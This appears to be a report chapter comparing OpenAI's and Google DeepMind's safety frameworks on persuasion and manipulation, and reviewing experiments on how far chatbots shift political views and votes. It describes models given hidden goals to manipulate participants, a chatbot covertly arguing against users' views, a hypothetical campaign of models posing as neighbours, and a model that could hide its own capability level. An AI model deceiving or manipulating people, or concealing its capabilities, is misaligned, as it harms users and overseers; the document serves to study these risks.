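AI developers also have their own criteria for which harms are serious enough to prepare for. They publish these in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list five months later. Much of this difference over information manipulation comes from what each company counts as severe harm.

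### How a developer chooses which risks to track

A framework starts with a way that a model could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The company's staff then work out which abilities the model would need to cause that harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the minimum set of these abilities a Critical Capability Level. The company builds tests that show how close a model is to that level, and plans the safeguards the model will need when it gets there.

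The disasters a company chooses to plan for largely determine which thresholds and tests its framework contains. If a company writes no scenario for a corrupted election, its framework will contain no threshold for one and require no test before release. The company may still take seriously a harm that it leaves out. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

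### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk in the first version of its framework: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. The category had four risk levels and included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

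| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
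| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could help control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing any model that still scored critical.

The scale measured how persuasive the content was, not how many people it reached. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but that a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost, so reach would follow automatically.

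The scale also ranked individual and societal harm together, with scams at medium and elections at high. A model that could write the script for the call to Deborah Del Mastro would probably have been rated medium. This ordering makes some sense, since swaying a country is harder than frightening one parent, but a model at the critical level could also persuade a single billionaire to hand over a fortune. The levels describe what a model can do, so an assessor can't use them to determine who was harmed. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and it is hard to see how anyone would test whether a chatbot matches a "country-wide change agent".

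### The five criteria of 2025

The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal path by which the most advanced AI would enable severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
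3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those perpetrators or at that cost, using tools such as those available in 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

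A second list, the Research Categories, covers capabilities that don't meet these five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there. It put persuasion on neither list, which is a stronger judgement than finding that persuasion fails one of the criteria.

Parts of the old category remain under other names. The Research Category on models that undermine their own safeguards includes deception, and the one on models that act for long periods without direction includes social engineering. The part that was removed is mainly AI's influence on public opinion, which is the most likely to cause societal harm.

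### An election campaign under the five criteria

Suppose a consultancy with twelve employees uses a frontier model to hold private conversations with two million undecided voters before a presidential election. The voters believe they are chatting with neighbours. The consultancy's candidate wins by 40,000 votes, and researchers later establish that the conversations changed more votes than that.

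The scenario is plausible in the ordinary sense, because one can trace a path from the conversations to the votes to the election result. But OpenAI's first criterion requires a path to severe harm, so whether the scenario meets it depends on what happens after the election.

A developer can partly measure a model's potential to manipulate people by asking participants for their opinions before and after they talk to it, as Google DeepMind does. The results may not closely track the potential for a stolen election, because real voters, unlike paid participants, may close the window after two messages.

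The scenario fails most clearly on severity. If the wrong candidate takes office and governs peacefully, nobody has died and nobody can put a figure on the damage. All the voters have been denied a fair election, but OpenAI's definition doesn't measure that loss. The scenario passes only if something further happens, such as the losing side taking up arms and thousands of people dying. Adding this is allowed because the criterion requires only a plausible scenario, but the deaths alone would then make the harm severe.

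OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, though its path to severe harm is similarly indirect. OpenAI's reason is that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", but it doesn't say how many people would die or from what. One could argue in the same way that an electorate unable to trust its own elections would cope badly with the next war or pandemic. OpenAI could reply that there are better tests for self-improvement and that it would be harder to reverse. Even so, severity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI tracks one indirect danger and not the other.

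Whether the scenario is net new depends on how precisely one describes it. Political operatives swung elections long before AI, but twelve people could not have held two million tailored conversations with the tools of 2021. Since OpenAI counts scale, perpetrator and cost as part of the outcome, the scenario should count as net new.

The fifth criterion is harder to judge. Votes shift over weeks, so most of the harm isn't instantaneous. A court might annul the result if the evidence arrived in time, and voters would get another chance at the next election. But neither remedy undoes what the government did in between, and a government that won through manipulation has good reason to manipulate voters again. I would call this harm hard to remedy rather than irremediable, so it probably fails the criterion.

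OpenAI has never specified which criterion persuasion fails. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The severity criterion seems at least as likely an explanation, because OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm in the same sentence that excludes persuasion.

### Whether societal solutions excuse the developer

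OpenAI's other reason is that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This is an odd reversal of European law, which imposes duties on the model's provider because a risk is systemic.

A risk can need both societal solutions and action by the developer. The argument's premise is true, since a developer can't repair an electoral law or teach schoolchildren to check sources, but it doesn't follow that the developer should stop testing its models. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion about other risks. If a model reaches the critical level in biology, OpenAI plans to contribute to societal solutions, namely better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and also to halt development until it has adequate safeguards.

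In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It also supports technical standards and state laws on content provenance, meaning records of where an image or video came from. Those records would help with a fake video of a candidate but do little about a chatbot that poses as a neighbour.

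Monitoring is the stronger part of this plan because an influence campaign needs many messages over days or weeks, so a developer may notice it and close the accounts before it has done much harm. With a biological weapon, a single successful user could be enough to cause severe harm. But monitoring works only where the developer can see how people use the model, and it starts after release.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in AI ethics, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology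 worried about a trend of companies dropping a risk just as their systems begin to approach it.

Radsch's objection is partly about individual harm. If a chatbot talks a child into self-harm, the harm is terrible, but one child is far below a threshold of thousands. The threshold therefore excludes grave harm to individuals as well as harm to elections.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn for anonymity, thought the removal was reasonable and that it was sensible to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than a weapons attack. Goldman and Kahn note, for example, that chatbots have persuaded people to question conspiracy theories. So a test that shows a model is persuasive doesn't show that anyone will be worse off.

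*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary otherwise quite critical of the company, also supports dropping persuasion from the framework. It expresses some concern about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less about AI changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe took no side and suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue.

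Mowshowitz opposes the removal. The framework may reasonably leave out harms that people can reverse, but persuasion could be impossible to reverse because its victims would no longer want to. A model at the old critical level could also convince people that it was not at that level. Mowshowitz argues that society can't be expected to organise a defence against that, and that a framework is meant to identify dangers before they arrive.

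This argument is strong for a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, but weaker for the models OpenAI had in mind, which might shift some voters by a few points and leave the rest of the country free to object. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below the critical level, and whether he is right depends on how persuasive models are. That uncertainty seems to me a good reason for OpenAI to have kept persuasion at least as a Research Category, a designation it created for risks it can't yet measure well.

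### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The company kept the level in version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 2026, and still labelled it "exploratory".

A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of its interactions with people, so that additional harm at a severe scale could reasonably be expected. Influencing one gullible user would not be systematic, and choosing a brand of toothpaste is presumably not a high-stakes context. The change also has to come from interaction with the model, which Google DeepMind (2026) elsewhere describes as direct contact between a human and an AI. The twelve-person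 consultancy's conversations fit that description well. The deepfake of Rob Wittman doesn't, because its viewers never talked to a model, and the IntelEye accounts fit only to the extent that people argued with them.

Google DeepMind sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for "severe" harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates process harms from outcome harms. A process harm occurs when manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, even if no other harm follows. Outcome harms are the results of manipulation, and can be economic, physical, psychological or societal. The framework covers only outcome harms, but the societal ones include "democratic degradation", so Google DeepMind could count the election scenario as severe even if nobody died. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that it had not reached the level.

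For Google DeepMind, "additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The AI Act's test instead compares the most advanced models with other models, so a new model exactly as manipulative as last year's adds nothing under that test but can still reach Google DeepMind's level. The two approaches differ less later in the process, because Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

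For a model that reaches the manipulation level, the framework recommends "Security level 2+" to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves who could then remove its safeguards. This level builds on the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, adding protection against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the addition, since earlier versions of the framework recommended only the second level.

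Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a higher security level because the harm would come relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. Stricter security would also slow innovation. The company recommends the same level, for other reasons, for models that could help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, so the choice of level doesn't show that it ranks manipulation below weapons. It reserves the third and fourth levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

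The point about speed is right for trust in recordings, which might take years to decline. It is less convincing for elections, where a campaign in the last three days can succeed before anyone responds. Slow harm may also be severe. For example, a thief who has copied a model's weights can keep using them for years.

The social defences presumably include journalism, fact-checking, platforms that remove fake accounts, and ordinary scepticism. They work to some extent, and nothing comparable protects people from a new virus. But they depend on people believing journalists and fact-checkers, and a successful campaign might undermine that trust. This makes them a poor reason for confidence, although they may still justify a moderate level of security while no model is near the threshold.

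Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set one for weapons and another for models that could evade human control, but none for manipulation. No tracked level would therefore cover a model's ability to distort a few local elections.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

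The wording resembles that of the EU's Code of Practice, with two differences. The Code covers distorted "behaviour or beliefs", while OpenAI names only behaviour, though a campaign to manipulate public opinion surely aims at beliefs. OpenAI's examples are all political and coordinated, so ordinary fraud seems to be outside the category. A ransom call could still come under loss of control if an AI agent made it without human direction, because that category includes autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it. The call to Del Mastro would not qualify, because a man made it.

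In the document's section on risk tiers, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation. It says that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and may change substantially, and that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still working out how to assess this one.

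The 2026 document leaves the 2025 decision in place. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new document, "systemic" means systemic under the AI Act or catastrophic under Californian law. OpenAI lists manipulation because the Code requires it, and still prefers the same remedy as before.

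That preference fits poorly with the Code, which requires testing before release. If a tier has no threshold, a regulator has nothing to compare a test result with. Google DeepMind has at least shown that a company can write a threshold and run an experiment against it, although OpenAI could argue that bad tests are worse than none.

The Preparedness Framework may change soon. After one of its models showed signs of critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to develop the framework further. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and OpenAI does not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applies the existing framework.

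### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Mowshowitz noted in April 2025 that similar frameworks at other companies lacked OpenAI's original persuasion category, and had praised OpenAI for including it. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the five criteria, and Mowshowitz traces the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm to Meta in particular.

That remark came before Google DeepMind added its level and before the duties in the AI Act began, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI does now. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has since published a separate framework for its legal obligations, according to the GovAI member's review. An assessor should therefore look for both documents from each company, because the legal one may cover manipulation even if the voluntary one does not. Any of the four that has signed the safety chapter of the Code must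 assess harmful manipulation, even if its own framework does not track it.

### Deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic" risks. OpenAI describes the law's threshold as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI's own threshold is at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for financial losses, but both thresholds are measured in deaths and dollars.

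| Threshold | People | Money | Harm to public information or elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not counted in itself |
| SB 53, in OpenAI's wording | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident | Not counted in itself |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation level | No figure | No figure | Included in how the company models the risk |
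| "Catastrophic" in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths | At least $100 billion | A society unable to discern facts |

Units of this kind don't distinguish individual from societal harm. If a gang's AI system emptied the accounts of 300,000 bank customers in one weekend and took $1.2 billion, the loss would exceed the Californian figure. But repaying the customers would remedy nearly all of it, so the harm would be collective. The twelve-person consultancy scores zero in these units, although it may have decided who governs a country.

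The phrase "a single incident" excludes still more harms. The scams in the survey that Arshad cites would not count, however large the total loss, because it came through millions of separate calls and messages. A gradual loss of trust in recordings would not count either, and neither would almost any other accumulative harm.

Still, there are good reasons to count deaths and dollars. People with very different politics can agree on how many people died, and a company can use the same scale for a virus, a cyberattack and a power failure. The alternative is to let a company's staff decide when a debate has become unhealthy, which should worry anyone who shares Coady's suspicion of the term "fake news". Google DeepMind's approach is broader, but without a figure for "severe", outsiders can't check whether the company applies the word consistently.

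Putting a dollar value on election outcomes wouldn't help much. A change of government in a large economy can shift hundreds of billions of dollars through taxes and spending, so almost any national election would pass the threshold, including one that a candidate won by honest argument. The parties also disagree about whether those policies count as damage.

A developer could instead base its threshold on votes. For example, a model might cross the threshold if it moved a larger share of voters in a controlled trial than the usual margin in a close national election, while hiding who was behind it. This measure would be as countable as a death toll, and no one would have to judge which candidate deserved to win. The developer would need good evidence of how far a conversation with a model shifts votes and whether the shift lasts until polling day.

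## Estimating how far AI shifts beliefs and votes

A threshold based on votes requires an estimate of how many votes AI conversations could change. For a campaign on behalf of one candidate, a simple formula gives that estimate:

shift in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × net share of those reached who switch candidate × share of the effect that lasts × (1 − share cancelled by opponents)

The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up, as a percentage of all votes. The formula starts with a 2 because each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes. "Net" means after subtracting people who switch the opposite way.

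| | Small campaign | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 10% | 50% |
| Net share of those reached who switch | 2% | 4% |
| Share of the effect that lasts until polling day | 40% | 50% |
| Share cancelled by opponents | 50% | 0% |
| Shift in margin | 0.08 points | 2 points |
| Shift in an election with 10 million votes | 8,000 votes | 200,000 votes |

In the election with 10 million votes, the small campaign talks to one million people and 20,000 of them switch. By polling day, 8,000 still hold their new view. Opponents offset half of that, and the remaining 4,000 switchers move the margin by 8,000 votes. These inputs are hypothetical. Experiments provide fair estimates of how many attentive people switch and how long the effect lasts, but much weaker evidence on how many voters a campaign can reach, and almost none on how much its opponents can undo.

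### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. In the average condition, agreement ended 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

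Someone who moves nine points, from 20 to 29, still disagrees with the proposal and would presumably still vote against it, so a nine-point shift doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. The formula requires the number of people who cross over. The better source for that number is an experiment on real elections by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

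Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 participants) and the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Before and after the chat, participants rated their preference between the candidates on a scale of 0 to 100 and said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbots argued for opposite candidates. For Canada and Poland, it includes only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions.

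| Election | Gap in preference (0–100) | Gap in stated votes for each candidate | Equivalent net share switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 points | 1.3% |
| Canada | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 points | 4.6% |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 points | 3.9% |

The last column is a rough conversion for use in the formula, calculated by adding the two gaps in stated votes and dividing by four. The sum is divided by two because the two groups heard opposite arguments, so a single campaign would produce only about half the gap. It is divided by two again because each switch moves the margin by two votes. The conversion assumes that both chatbots were about equally persuasive.

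The 2 and 4 percent in the worked example are therefore realistic for people who take part in such a conversation. American voters probably moved less because they already knew a lot about Donald Trump and had firm views, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. The estimates are also quite uncertain. The 8.4-point gap for Mark Carney could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 12 points.

In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots. Much of the research on campaigns measures effects on people who can ignore the message, whereas Lin's participants had agreed to a conversation and, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

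### Facts, speed and accuracy

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, which reduced the gap in candidate preference from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

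A later project shows how much AI's persuasive advantage depends on the volume of text it produces. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale, and professional canvassers by 5.9. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

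That result suggests that an AI agent running a fake social media account like IntelEye's has only a small persuasive advantage over a paid human commenter, because a two-line comment under someone else's post has no room for thirty claims. Such accounts also make an opinion look popular, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

Many of the models' claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and it rated 81 percent as accurate. They checked the model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30 percent of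 claims were inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai add that, in Lin's experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all of them were told to stick to the facts.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Listeners are a weak safeguard, because in the contest with debaters, whether people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A campaign could therefore try to persuade people honestly and still mislead many of them.

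### Model size and personal targeting

Larger models persuade better, but only slightly. In the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had refined for release, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one further.

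Special training could also make a small model about as persuasive as a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues built a scoring model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and had a chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scoring model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a large model.

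This makes persuasion in short political chats poor evidence of the kind of risk the AI Act requires, which is one specific to the most advanced models. The models in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, so a provider or regulator would have to repeat the comparison with current ones. Advanced models might also add to the risk in ways that a nine-minute chat can't show, such as by planning a campaign and running it for weeks.

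The evidence for personal targeting is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of adapting arguments to a person's views and background, which together added 0.43 points. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference when the chatbot didn't personalise its arguments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored messages nor an interactive exchange was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their finding on interaction conflicts with the *Science* result that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written text. The *Science* experiments were far larger and deserve more weight on that point.

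In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones, so a campaign with poor data could raise less by targeting its messages.

Data about voters could still be useful to a manipulator. These experiments tested whether tailoring the argument helps once someone is listening. A campaign can also use personal data to choose whom to contact, such as undecided voters in three marginal districts, and then send them all the same message. That would increase the number of useful conversations without making any one of them more persuasive.

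### What lasts until polling day

People drift back towards their old views. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, along with a somewhat larger share of the change in stated votes. They made this estimate by comparing each person's immediate change with their later change. When they compared the two groups at the follow-up instead, the remaining difference in preference was of similar size but too small to distinguish from chance.

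The longest follow-up gives a much lower figure. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the contest with debaters and canvassers for their views again after five to ten months. The effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

The 40 and 50 percent figures in the worked example therefore suit a conversation held a few weeks before the vote. For one held the previous winter, 15 percent would be a better guess. If all the small campaign's conversations had happened that early, its 8,000 votes would shrink to 3,000. A manipulator who knows this will wait until the last days. Repeating the message might slow the decay, but these follow-ups measured the effect of only one or two conversations.

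### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion affects an election only if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, after talking to an AI. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. When the AI had argued for the petition, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study, and 19.7 points in the other, than those who had chatted about a neutral topic.

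The models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also got people to sign, but less effectively than the other seven strategies. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the cause, but it mainly got signatures from people who already did.

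The formula counts only voters who switch, so it leaves out this second effect. A supporter who votes instead of staying home changes the margin by one vote, rather than the two from a switch. Lin and colleagues found signs of this effect in the United States, where Trump and Harris supporters who weren't already certain to vote said they were more likely to do so after talking to a chatbot that supported their candidate. But people often overstate their intention to vote, and signing an online petition can take much less time than voting, so any estimate of the number of extra voters would be little more than a guess.

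### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, some of it legitimate. Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation itself, using the method behind its finding that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's manipulation level. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two made-up food supplements.

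A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards an option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

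The study separates how often a model manipulates (its propensity) from how well the manipulation works (its efficacy). To measure propensity, a second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal and not told to manipulate.

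More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree when it disparaged another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting.

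The chatbot's success also varied by subject and country. It did best on investments and worst on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the evidence on political persuasion comes from British and American experiments, so it may be a poor guide to an election in India.

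The study only partly helps to classify the harm as systemic or individual. Its measure of efficacy counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by a sound argument, so it doesn't isolate the harm from manipulation. It reports odds relative to one-sided cards, and these odds can't be converted into votes. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied conversations between one person and one model, and only partly addressed the manipulation of groups or societies. They tested only text, and didn't test models as tools for writing propaganda. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind will look at audio, video and images next, which would bring its tests closer to the cloned voice that Deborah Del Mastro heard.

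### What benchmarks cover

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six benchmarks match 22 capabilities and tendencies from the EU's Code of Practice, including the capability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive". They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2 percent tested whether it performs reliably. The other 20 items, including manipulation, together accounted for about 7 percent.

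The six benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, so they are unlikely to reveal much about manipulation. Among the specialised benchmarks for manipulation, *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 strategies in 1,000 multi-turn conversations, and found clear differences among 13 models. But a language model played the user, and another AI judged the results. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in artificial dialogues than in conversations with real participants, so such benchmarks may exaggerate how often a model manipulates.

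A more basic limitation is that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and a simulated user can't show that. Benchmarks can compare how often models try to manipulate, which helps to spot a new model that behaves worse than the last one, but they can't supply any of the inputs to the vote formula. A provider that relied on benchmarks alone would have a weak basis for the risk estimate that the Code requires.

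### Paid attention and daily use

Almost all the evidence on switching comes from paid survey participants, who have set aside time, been given a political topic, and expect to read the replies. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has no reason to discuss taxes and can close the window if it brings them up. Participants in the *Science* experiments needed only two exchanges to collect their fee and averaged seven, so many seem to have been interested, but they had already chosen to take part in a study.

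The best evidence on ordinary use comes from an eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with familiar features such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 people from a pool of registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

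| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Part of the reason is that participants rarely saw the hidden message. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had seen a mention, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen. They were also paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

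The message also had little effect on the people who did receive it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open chat. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the experiment.

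We therefore can't multiply the number of chatbot users by the switching rates from Lin's experiments. Those rates apply only to people who have a sustained political conversation, which seems to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked for a voting recommendation.

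The share of conversations that concern the election, however, understates the share of voters who discuss it with AI. If election talk were spread evenly across users, about 40 percent of people who had ten conversations a week for ten weeks would bring up the election at least once. The true share is below 40 percent because election talk surely isn't spread evenly. Velez and colleagues expect it to come mostly from politically engaged people, who are the hardest to persuade. A company with access to the records could calculate the true share.

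An outside campaign must also pay to reach its audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, the 20,000 people who initially switch in the small example would cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million, compared with $2 million by traditional methods. That saving doesn't fundamentally change politics. The estimate predates the newest models, and it would fall if campaigns found an easier way to get voters talking to chatbots.

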